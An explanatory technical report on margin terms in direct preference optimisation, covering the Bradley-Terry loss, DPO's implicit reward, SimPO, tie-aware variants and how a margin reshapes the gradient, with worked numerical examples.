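# Margin terms in direct preference optimisation: their effect on the loss, the gradient and the implicit reward

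## What are the Bradley-Terry loss and DPO's implicit reward?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a shorter alternative to a procedure that uses reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this kind of training mostly shapes style and matters of taste, and is used alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

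DPO uses one loss function, and many later variants subtract a number, called the margin, from a quantity inside it. That quantity is the difference between two rewards, although DPO does not require building a reward model. The explanation of where these rewards come from starts with taste tests.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l. The Bradley-Terry model describes such comparisons by giving each item a positive strength s and setting the probability that item 1 beats item 2 to s₁ / (s₁ + s₂).

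Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to sensory testing, where a judge's palate tires so quickly that the judge can compare only about two samples at a time. One early example compared pork roasts from hogs on different diets. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used the same formula for chess in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*.

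In an example from Bradley's chapter, tasters compared four versions of one product, and the fitted strengths were 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. The model therefore predicts that tasters will choose the second version over the first 83% of the time; they actually chose it in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. Tasters never compared the third and fourth versions with each other, but the model can still estimate a 62% chance that they would choose the third, because they compared both with the first two. The predictions depend only on the ratios between strengths, so they stay the same if all four strengths are doubled.

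For language models it is handier to work with the logarithm of the strength, which is the reward r. The formula then becomes

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Reversing the sign gives the complement, so a difference of −1 gives 27%.

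The main assumption of the Bradley-Terry model is that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1. Human preferences may not follow this rule. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, also ask why a model built for tournaments should suit language data, where most responses are compared with few others. A chess player's strength can be estimated from many games, but a response that appears in a single pair has no such record, so its reward has to come from a neural network that has learned from the text of other pairs.

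### The procedure that DPO replaces

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the Bradley-Terry model directly. Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to give each response a score r(x, y). They choose its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over the pairs,

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the judge's choice. The loss is 0.105 if that probability was 90%, 0.693 if it was 50%, and 2.303 if it was 10%.

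The second stage trains the language model itself, which this literature calls the policy and writes as π. The aim is high reward without wandering too far from a frozen starting model, the reference policy π_ref. Formally, the training maximises the average over the policy's own responses of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The average of the log term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between policy and reference, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without the penalty a policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The usual algorithm for this stage, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), has to generate new text throughout training, is difficult to run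 and needs a lot of compute.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO optimises the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The derivation has four steps, and the first is the most important.

**The best policy for a given reward.** Fix a prompt. Dividing the objective by β and flipping its sign turns the problem into minimising the average, over responses drawn from π, of log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β))]. The denominator is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. It would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1, and dividing by its sum makes it one:

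π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and π_r, minus log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, only the KL divergence matters for choosing the policy. It is never negative and is zero only when π = π_r, so the best policy is π_r.

Suppose only two responses exist, the reference policy gives each 50%, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The reweighting gives them probabilities proportional to e and 1, so the best policy picks the better response 73% of the time. Z(x) is easy to compute here, but for a real language model the sum runs over every possible string of text, so computing it exactly is infeasible.

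**The reward, solved from the policy.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Anyone who knows the optimal policy therefore knows the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels when they are subtracted. This makes DPO practical, because it never has to compute the intractable sum Z(x).

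**The loss.** What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of policies. Putting the model in training, π_θ, where the optimal policy stood, and maximising the likelihood of the labels as before, gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(βh), where h = log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

The log-ratio gap h is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. A response's implicit reward is β times its log-ratio, so the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's is Δ = βh, the reward gap. Several papers call Δ the "reward margin", which is easy to confuse with the margin term that later variants subtract from Δ.

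The final DPO formula has no explicit KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. DPO is exactly equivalent to RLHF only at the optimum, and only if the policy can represent any distribution and the judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The equivalence is not guaranteed for a network partway through training on finite data.

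### Why only differences count

Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves the differences between those rewards unchanged. The predicted preferences therefore stay the same, and comparison data cannot reveal the change. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the optimal policy also stays the same, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and Z(x) and cancels. Rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt are therefore equivalent, in that they predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy.

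They also prove that, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability, each family contains exactly one member that equals β times a log-ratio, namely the one for which Z(x) is 1. DPO therefore loses no generality by using log-ratios as rewards. But the zero point for each prompt is a convention, so implicit rewards of 0.1 on one prompt and 0.3 on another are no evidence about which answer a judge would like more.

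### A worked pair

This report uses the following example throughout. Each log-probability is for a whole response, summed over its tokens (the word-pieces that a model produces one at a time).

| | Reference policy | Trained model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | −42 | −41 | +1 | 0.1 |
| Loser | −40 | −43 | −3 | −0.3 |
| Winner minus loser | −2 | +2 | h = 4 | Δ = 0.4 |

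The reference policy gave the loser about 7.4 times the winner's probability (e² ≈ 7.4), and training has exactly reversed that ratio. Before the first update, the trained model and the reference policy are the same, so h is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With h at 4, the reward gap is 0.4, the implied chance that a judge prefers the winner is σ(0.4), or just under 60%, and the loss is 0.513. Most of the gap comes from the fall in the loser's probability. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, stresses that the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so a model can lower it by any mixture of raising the winner's and lowering the loser's.

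Earlier in the same run, the winner is at −41.5 and the loser at −40.5. The winner has gained 0.5 on the reference and the loser has dropped 0.5, so h is 1 and the reward gap is 0.1. The policy therefore already ranks the pair correctly as a reward model, but the loser is still 2.7 times as probable as the winner. The two rankings can differ because the implicit reward measures change since the start of training, while the probability of producing a response also depends on its starting value.

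*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact condition for this. If the reference policy favours the loser by c in log-probability, the trained model favours the winner only once h reaches c, which is when the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc). Here c is 2, so the threshold is 0.598. While the loss is between 0.693 and 0.598, the reward ranks the pair correctly but the model still gives the loser the higher probability. If the reference policy had favoured the loser by 20, the loss would have to fall to 0.127.

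### Three measures of success

Because of this, it matters which quantity a paper reports when it claims that a method "ranks" responses better.

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the winner has the higher implicit reward, meaning h is positive. It is the natural measure of how well the policy works as a reward model.

Likelihood ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the winner the higher probability. Chen and colleagues consider it the more practically important of the two accuracies, since users receive text sampled from the model, not from its ratio to the reference. It can be computed from either summed or per-token average log-probabilities, and the two can disagree because longer responses tend to have lower sums. If the winner in the worked pair had 30 tokens and the loser 20, the reference policy would average −1.4 per token on the winner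 and −2.0 on the loser, so it would rank the pair correctly by averages but wrongly by sums. Neither version is clearly correct. Averaging removes the penalty on length, but nobody knows how to sample text from a length-averaged likelihood.

Measured ranking accuracies are low. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly by summed probability and 54% by the per-token average. Perfect optimisation on the raters' true vote shares would have given 98% or 99% at the median setting of β. Chen and colleagues also ran DPO on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. When the validation loss was at its lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly.

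Win rate is measured on new responses instead of the training pairs. A judge, now usually another language model, compares each of the model's responses with a baseline's response to the same prompt. Of these measures, win rate is the closest to what developers care about, but also the easiest to distort. In a summarisation test by Rafailov and colleagues, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% when the question also mentioned concision, because with the simpler question it favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. A length-controlled win rate corrects statistically for a judge's preference for length.

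In the DPO run of Chen and colleagues, win rate and likelihood ranking accuracy rose together early on, while the model was still close to the reference policy. Later, ranking accuracy kept improving as the win rate fell. A method that makes a model better at ranking given answers therefore does not necessarily make it better at writing good ones.

### What the label leaves out

The Bradley-Terry loss and DPO's implicit reward rely on labels that record which response won, but not by how much. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) contrast a pair in which one answer is slightly better with a pair in which the rejected answer is toxic. If h is 4 for both pairs, each has a DPO loss of 0.513.

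In principle, the Bradley-Terry model can distinguish clear wins from close calls, since a larger difference in reward should produce a more lopsided vote, such as 95 judges in 100 rather than 60. But most preference datasets have a single rater per pair or publish only the majority's choice, so the vote share isn't in the training data. Some annotators do give finer judgements, such as those for Meta's Llama 2, who chose among four grades from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Plain DPO has no term for such a grade, and Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, lists this equal treatment of all pairs among the weaknesses that later variants try to fix. Subtracting a margin from βh, larger for clearer wins, is about the smallest change to the loss that would take the grade into account.

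## What does it mean to subtract a margin from the reward gap?

With a margin m, the loss on a preference pair becomes

−log σ(Δ − m).

Setting m to 0 gives plain DPO, and any other value shifts the loss curve horizontally by m without changing its shape. In the worked pair, where Δ is 0.4, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.513 to 1.037. The loss would return to 0.513 only if the reward gap grew to 1.4, which at β = 0.1 means a log-ratio gap of 14 instead of 4.

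In plain DPO, σ(Δ) is the modelled probability that a judge prefers the winner. How to interpret σ(Δ − m) as a probability is less obvious, and the literature contains several answers.

### From costly mistakes to SimPO

Margin terms are older than preference training for language models. In *Softmax-Margin CRFs*, Gimpel and Smith (2010) trained models that choose a whole structure, such as a parse of a sentence. Ordinary likelihood training treats all wrong structures alike. They used a method recently introduced by speech-recognition researchers, which adds a cost to the score of each wrong structure during training, so that the correct structure needs a larger lead over a bad mistake than over a small one.

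Suppose there are only two candidates, a correct one with score r_w and a wrong one with score r_l and cost m. The correct one then has probability

e^(r_w) / (e^(r_w) + e^(r_l + m)) = σ(r_w − r_l − m),

which is the margin loss before taking the logarithm. Amini and colleagues point out this connection and add a restriction: a cost cannot be negative, whereas the offset in their own method, DPO with an offset (ODPO), can be.

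*Llama 2* (2023) subtracts a margin from the gap between the scores that a separate reward model gives two responses. The margin is larger when the annotator expressed a stronger preference, so that clearly different responses get more widely separated scores. ODPO applies the same idea to DPO's implicit rewards and computes its margin, called an offset, from scores of the two responses. SimPO uses the same margin for every pair.

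### SimPO's loss in full

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, change the reward as well as adding a margin. A response's reward is β times its average log-probability per token, (β/|y|) log π_θ(y | x), where |y| is the number of tokens. The full loss is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ ).

This reward doesn't use a reference policy, which saves the memory and computation of running a second model. Meng and colleagues also argue that it matches generation more closely, since generation roughly favours text with a high average log-probability under the model. Without the division by length, a long winner would have a lower summed log-probability than a short loser, and could outscore it only if training inflated the probabilities of the winner's tokens.

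Under the SimPO loss, the worked pair is past the margin before training begins. The winner has 30 tokens and the loser 20, as before. Here β = 2 and γ = 1, both within the ranges that Meng and colleagues recommend (2.0 to 2.5 for β, 0.5 to 1.5 for γ). The average log-probabilities per token are initially −1.4 and −2.0, so the reward gap is 1.2 and the loss is 0.598. At the later point in the run, the gap is 1.57 and the loss is 0.449. The starting gap in SimPO depends on the initial model, whereas every pair in DPO starts with a gap of 0, m short of the margin.

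SimPO's reward is not derived from the KL-penalised objective that gives DPO its log-ratios, so Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, varied preference data and the general robustness of large models to keep the policy near its starting point. They justify γ by analogy with classifiers, where a wider margin between two classes typically improves performance on new examples.

The margin γ is a target for the gap between the winner's and loser's rewards, not a constraint on it. When the gap equals γ, the loss is still 0.693, and it keeps falling smoothly as the gap widens. Saying that γ ensures the winner's reward exceeds the loser's by at least that amount is therefore a little too strong.

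### The chance of a lead larger than m

Amini and colleagues interpret σ(Δ − m) as a probability. Suppose a judge perceives each reward with some random noise, so the winner appears to have reward R_w = r_w + noise and the loser R_l = r_l + noise. Let the two noise terms be independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians often use for the largest of many random values. They prove that σ(Δ − m) is then exactly the probability that R_w − R_l is greater than m.

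1. For a Gumbel variable located at r_l, the chance of falling below a value t is exp(−e^(r_l − t)).
2. The density of R_w at t is e^(r_w − t) · exp(−e^(r_w − t)). Multiplying this by the chance that R_l is below t, and integrating over all t, gives the chance that the winner appears better: ∫ e^(r_w − t) · exp(−Z e^(−t)) dt, where Z here stands for e^(r_w) + e^(r_l).
3. Substituting u = e^(−t) turns this into e^(r_w) times the integral of e^(−Zu) from 0 to infinity, which is e^(r_w)/Z. That equals σ(r_w − r_l), the Bradley-Terry probability.
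4. The noisy gap exceeds m exactly when R_w exceeds R_l + m. Adding m to R_l only moves its location to r_l + m, so step 3 applies again and gives σ(r_w − r_l − m), or σ(Δ − m).

Amini and colleagues take the last step by way of the logistic distribution, which the difference between two such Gumbel variables follows. (They give its variance as 1. It is the scale that is 1, and the variance is π²/3, but the result does not depend on this.)

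In the worked pair, the noisy gap is above 0 in 60% of draws and above 1 in 35%. The theorem is correct, but it does not establish that a preference label records a gap above 1. A judge who perceives a gap of 0.3 gives the same label as one who perceives a gap of 3.

### Home advantage for the loser

Meng and colleagues note in a footnote that the margin is called "home advantage" in Bradley-Terry models. To account for playing at home, a modeller multiplies the home team's strength by a constant, which adds the constant's logarithm to the team's reward. According to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977 to adjust for presentation order in the same way, by multiplying the strength of the item presented first.

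Subtracting a margin m from the reward gap is equivalent to adding m to the rejected response's reward, since σ(Δ − m) = σ(r_w − (r_l + m)). This multiplies the rejected response's strength, e^(r_l), by e^m, or about 2.7 when m is 1. The margin acts like a home advantage for the rejected response, so the preferred response needs a reward m higher to have even odds of winning.

The analogy is flawed because home advantage is settled before the match, whereas the margin goes to whichever response loses. If the second response in the worked pair had a fixed home advantage of 1, the first would win 35% of the time and the second 65%. With the margin, if the judge had picked the second response, the first would have had the advantage, and the loss would have used σ(−0.4 − 1), or 20%. The two possible labels therefore have probabilities of 35% and 20%, which add up to 55% rather than 100%.

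Such a margin is label-tied, since it always counts against the response labelled the winner. An offset is response-tied if it is a difference between scores attached to the two responses, so that it changes sign when the label does. R-DPO, one of the methods that Meng and colleagues compare with SimPO, adds the response-tied offset α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to Δ, so a winner that is longer than the loser needs a smaller lead. This is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model in which every response receives a bonus of α per token, so the two responses' probabilities of winning add up to 1.

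### Room for a tie

The missing probability under a label-tied margin has a natural interpretation. For m above 0,

1 − σ(Δ − m) − σ(−Δ − m) = σ(Δ + m) − σ(Δ − m),

and the right-hand side is the chance that the noisy gap lies between −m and m. If neither response has a perceptible lead, a judge might well call it a tie.

| Outcome for the worked pair (Δ = 0.4) | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the winner | 59.9% | 35.4% |
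| Tie | 0% | 44.8% |
| Judge prefers the loser | 40.1% | 19.8% |

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published this model in 1967. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that they had in mind judges who cannot perceive small differences. Under this interpretation, the margin is the judges' threshold of perception. Two equally good responses tie 24% of the time with a margin of 0.5, 46% with a margin of 1 and 50% with a margin of log 3 (about 1.1). A negative margin can't be interpreted this way, because the two labels' probabilities add up to more than 1.

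Rao and Kupper's model accounts for all three outcomes of a comparison, but preference datasets usually contain only two. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 had to choose one response even when they were unsure, and those choices were hard to predict. On the helpfulness test set, Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with 54.7% of the "negligibly better / unsure" choices and 80.7% of the "significantly better" ones. Some developers discard close pairs instead. Chen, Yang and colleagues cite the Llama 3 team, which ran DPO only on pairs that annotators had graded "better" or "significantly better".

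Training a label-tied margin on such data means that the loss is no longer the likelihood of any complete model of the labels. It reserves 44.8% of the probability for an outcome that the dataset cannot contain. If judges did sometimes declare ties and somebody then removed them, the correct probability for the remaining label would be the chance of a win given that there was no tie. In the worked pair that is 35.4 / (35.4 + 19.8), or 64%. The margin loss splits accordingly:

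−log σ(Δ − m) = −log P(this label, given no tie) − log P(no tie).

For the worked pair, 1.037 is the sum of 0.444, which depends on which response the judge chose, and 0.594, which does not. The second part shrinks as Δ moves away from 0 in either direction, so it favours large gaps whatever the label. A model trained this way may still be useful, but σ(Δ) no longer estimates the share of judges who would prefer the winner.

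Roger Davidson's 1970 model of ties does not need a margin. The chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, and the odds of one response winning rather than the other equal the ratio of their strengths. Discarding the ties therefore leaves exactly the Bradley-Terry model. In the worked pair, those odds are e^0.4, or 1.49 to 1, for both Davidson and Bradley-Terry, but 1.79 to 1 for Rao and Kupper with a margin of 1.

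### Training on tied pairs

Collecting ties and training on them would complete the likelihood. Chen, Yang and colleagues built two DPO variants that do this, DPO-RK from Rao and Kupper's model and DPO-D from Davidson's. On a pair with a clear preference, the DPO-RK loss is −log σ(Δ − m). On a tied pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the tie probability. This loss is lowest at Δ = 0, so training pulls the two implicit rewards together. They set m to log 3, assuming that equally good responses tie half the time.

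For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with an automatic metric. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. They had no such scores for summarisation, so they first trained a model with DPO and treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as tied.

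Adding the tied pairs to plain DPO, with the marginally better response as the winner, made the results worse at nearly every distance from the reference policy. Adding the same pairs did not harm DPO-RK or DPO-D. Models trained with these two methods stayed closer to the reference policy than plain DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and their translations and summaries were about as good.

The variants were much better than plain DPO at recognising ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues used Rao and Kupper's probabilities to classify held-out translation pairs as clear or tied, at β = 0.1. Plain DPO trained on clear pairs classified 87% of the clear pairs correctly but only 33% of the tied ones, while DPO-RK classified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the tied ones correctly. The reward gaps on tied pairs explain the difference, with a standard deviation of 13.2 under plain DPO and 1.3 under DPO-RK.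 Without ties in its training data, the plain DPO model gave one response a probability close to 1 of being preferred, even though the two were nearly equal in quality. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, describes the same weakness in reward models trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which often gave tied pairs sizeable gaps.

These results don't isolate the margin's effect, because Chen, Yang and colleagues always trained DPO-RK on clear and tied pairs together. They note that on clear pairs alone, DPO-RK would be identical to ODPO with a fixed offset.

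Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran that comparison in *TODO*. Their method also uses Rao and Kupper's model, with m = 0.5, and they used it to train on sets of 20,000 pairs in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. They counted two responses as tied if GPT-4 had given them the same quality score. In ordinary use, one response in such a pair can still be labelled the winner. In one popular dataset, for example, two near-identical answers about the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5, but one is marked as preferred. With 0% ties, TODO is DPO with a fixed margin.

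In that condition, the margin raised the average over six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks from 66.2 to 71.0 for Mistral-7B, and from 70.8 to 71.0 for Llama 3-8B. The Mistral gain looks large mainly because plain DPO had lowered the model's score from 69.3. Replacing a tenth of the data with ties raised plain DPO's score to 70.6, so little of the gain can be attributed to the margin. Neither method improved on Llama 3's starting score of 71.1.

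Accuracy at predicting held-out preferences is closer to what the loss trains, and there the margin alone had no consistent effect. Guo and colleagues report these figures for Mistral-7B:

| Training data | Plain DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (AI-scored), no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (human votes), no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |

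TODO's lead is larger on both datasets when they include ties, which is consistent with the margin working best as part of the model it came from. But the differences are only a point or two, and on UltraFeedback TODO itself did slightly better without ties.

### Grades as intervals

The same reasoning extends to graded labels. Suppose the threshold for "better" is a noisy gap of 1 and the threshold for "significantly better" is 2. A label of "better" should then mean a gap between 1 and 2, because the judge could have chosen "significantly better" and didn't. A loss that uses 1 and 2 as margins instead treats "better" as any gap above 1. If the model's reward gap is 5, the chance of a noisy gap between 1 and 2 is 3%, but the margin loss uses the chance of a gap above 1, which is 98%. The margin loss matches the true likelihood only for the top grade, which has no upper limit.

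Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object more broadly that margin losses come with no account of how annotators choose their grades. They instead use the ordered logit model, a standard tool for ranked categories, which gives each grade an interval and learns the boundaries from the data. The middle interval is for responses that are about equal. With only that interval and one on either side, the model reduces to Rao and Kupper's.

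Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three base models on two datasets with seven grades, and tested them on two benchmarks. The version with symmetric boundaries beat the margin loss in nine of the twelve comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. It also predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of held-out pairs, compared with 16.1% for a margin-trained model with boundaries fitted to its reward gaps. Afsharrad and colleagues also give a DPO version of the method, with Δ in place of the reward model's score gap, but leave testing it to future work.

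## How does a margin change the gradient?

Gradient descent updates a model's parameters according to the slope of the loss, not its value. A positive margin shifts the DPO loss curve to the right, so the curve is steeper at any given reward gap Δ than it would be without the margin.

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z). With z = Δ − m, the slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap is −σ(m − Δ). A fixed margin has no gradient of its own, and neither do the reference policy's frozen probabilities, so the chain rule gives

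gradient = −β · σ(m − Δ) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)].

Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient without a margin. Adding a margin changes only the weight in front of the bracket, from σ(−Δ) to σ(m − Δ). In plain DPO, this weight is the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. With a margin, it is the probability that the noisy gap in Amini and colleagues' theorem is less than m. In both versions, a training step moves against the gradient, towards a higher log-probability for the winner and a lower one for the loser. Both log-probabilities can still fall in practice, because they depend on the same parameters.

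In the worked pair, with β = 0.1 and Δ = 0.4, a margin of 1 raises the weight from 0.401 to 0.646, an increase of 61%.

SimPO weights the gradient in the same way, using its own reward gap, but also divides each response's gradient by the response's length. Meng and colleagues argue that without this division, long responses receive larger updates and dominate training. Before training, the worked pair has a SimPO reward gap of 1.2, and setting γ = 1 raises the pair's weight from 0.231 to 0.450.

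### Which pairs gain the most weight

The effect of the margin depends on how well the model already separates the pair. Writing each weight as a fraction gives σ(m − Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(Δ−m)) and σ(−Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^Δ). Their ratio is

(1 + e^Δ) / (1 + e^(Δ−m)).

If Δ is very negative, both exponentials are close to 0 and the ratio is close to 1. If Δ is large, the exponentials dominate and the ratio approaches e^Δ / e^(Δ−m), which is e^m. For m = 1:

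| Reward gap Δ | Weight without margin | Weight with m = 1 | Ratio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (badly misranked) | 0.953 | 0.982 | 1.03 | 0.029 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.500 | 0.731 | 1.46 | 0.231 |
| 3 (well separated) | 0.047 | 0.119 | 2.51 | 0.072 |

A badly misranked pair already has nearly the maximum weight of 1, so a margin can add very little. A fixed margin gives the largest proportional increase to pairs the model already ranks correctly. The absolute increase is largest at Δ = m/2, where the pair is ranked correctly but is only halfway to the margin.

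Many pairs may be close to that point. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) plotted the reward gaps of a Mistral model under SimPO's objective and found that a large majority clustered around zero. They regard these pairs as ambiguous and their labels as the least trustworthy.

### Early and late in training

Every pair in DPO starts with a reward gap of 0, so a constant margin of 1 initially multiplies every pair's gradient by 1.46. Under plain gradient descent, this would be equivalent to a 46% higher learning rate. No margin can more than double the initial gradient, because the gradient's initial weight is 0.5 without a margin and cannot exceed 1 with one.

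Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, largely cancels even this scaling. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size, so multiplying all gradients by 1.46 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. *Adam* (2014), which introduced the method, lists this invariance among the method's advantages. According to *Unit Scaling* (2023), the invariance is exact only if the factor stays constant over all training steps and ε, a small number that guards against division by zero, is set to zero.

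The factor varies across pairs once their reward gaps spread out. If a batch contains the three pairs in the table, with brackets of equal size, then without a margin the misranked pair supplies 63.5% of the total weight and the well-separated pair 3.2%. With m = 1, those shares become 53.6% and 6.5%. Adam does not undo this redistribution, because it rescales the batch's combined gradient rather than each pair's contribution. In SimPO the redistribution begins at the first step, since pairs start with different gaps.

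A very large margin would effectively remove the weighting. At m = 10, all three pairs have weights above 0.999. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version of DPO without the weight and found that it could make the language model degenerate. Meng and colleagues report that models trained with SimPO can also degenerate as γ grows, which is consistent with losing the weighting but could have other causes.

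At the other extreme, when training has made every reward gap large, the loss log(1 + e^(m−Δ)) is approximately e^m · e^(−Δ), so a constant margin again multiplies every pair's loss by the same factor. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, prove a stronger result for linear classifiers on linearly separable data. As the weights grow, their direction approaches the same solution whatever constants the loss adds to the scores, even if the constants differ between classes. Only multiplying the scores by different factors changes the final direction. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) proves that gradient descent with such added constants has the same limit.

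This result is a poor guide to an ordinary DPO run, because a language model is not a linear classifier. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) also points out that even linear models approach the limit extremely slowly, and Meng and colleagues trained on each preference pair only once. In a run that short, the uneven weights in the table matter more than the eventual limit.

### Is the extra weight wasted?

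Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) argue in *AMaPO* that a fixed margin misdirects training effort. Under SimPO, a correctly ordered pair can still have a reward difference smaller than γ, which gives it a gradient weight above 0.5. They call this overfitting and propose a margin that adapts to each pair.

"Overfitting" here describes the size of the gradient, not a measured loss of accuracy on new data. The weight always falls as Δ rises, so under a shared margin, a misranked pair has more weight than a correctly ranked one, though the difference is smaller than without the margin.

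Deng and colleagues identify the opposite problem in plain DPO: the weight can shrink before the model makes the winner more probable than the loser. This can happen when the reference policy prefers the loser, because its initial preference acts as a built-in margin. The worked pair has this problem early in training. At h = 1, the plain DPO weight has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.475, although the loser is still more probable than the winner. A margin of 1 raises the weight to 0.711.

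The effect is larger when the reference policy strongly favours the loser. If it favoured the loser by 20 in log-probability, the winner would become more probable than the loser only once h passed 20 (Δ = 2). There, plain DPO's weight is 0.119, and a margin of 1 raises it to 0.269. Some of the extra weight that a margin gives pairs with a positive reward gap therefore goes to pairs in which the loser is still more probable.

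### Why the margin is not a floor

The offset in Amini and colleagues' loss, like SimPO's γ, is only a target, although they write that minimising the loss "enforces" a lead of at least the offset. When Δ reaches m, the weight is 0.5, the same as for every pair at the start of plain DPO. It falls to 0.269 when Δ is 1 above m and to 0.047 when Δ is 3 above, but it never reaches zero. Δ may never reach m for some pairs, because training ends after a limited number of steps and different pairs can pull the same parameters in opposite directions.

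Meng and colleagues found that raising γ flattened the distribution of learned reward gaps. This is also more consistent with the margin gradually widening the gaps than with it enforcing a minimum, which would make them cluster just above γ.

The hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), is closer to a floor because it is zero for every gap above m. Sun and colleagues start from the requirement that the winner's reward exceed the loser's by the margin, write the shortfall as a hinge loss, and replace it with −log σ(Δ − m) as a smooth approximation. The two losses are close when the gap is far from the margin, but at the margin the hinge loss is 0 and the logistic loss is 0.693.

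### Logistic, hinge and squared losses

SLiC-HF is a preference-training method that uses a hinge loss, and identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses a squared one. Their formulas, beside that of DPO with a margin, are:

- Logistic (DPO with a margin): −log σ(Δ − m)
- Hinge (SLiC-HF): max(0, δ − [log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x)])
- Squared (IPO): (h − 1/(2τ))²

Each loss compares a gap with a target: m for the logistic loss, δ for the hinge loss and 1/(2τ) for the squared loss. The table gives the negative of each loss's slope with respect to its own gap. Training widens the gap when this number is positive and narrows it when the number is negative. The three gaps have different units, so the pattern down each column matters more than the sizes across a row.

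| Position of the gap | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 below the target | 0.953 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 below | 0.731 | 1 | 2 |
| At the target | 0.5 | drops from 1 to 0 | 0 |
| 1 above | 0.269 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 above | 0.047 | 0 | −6 |

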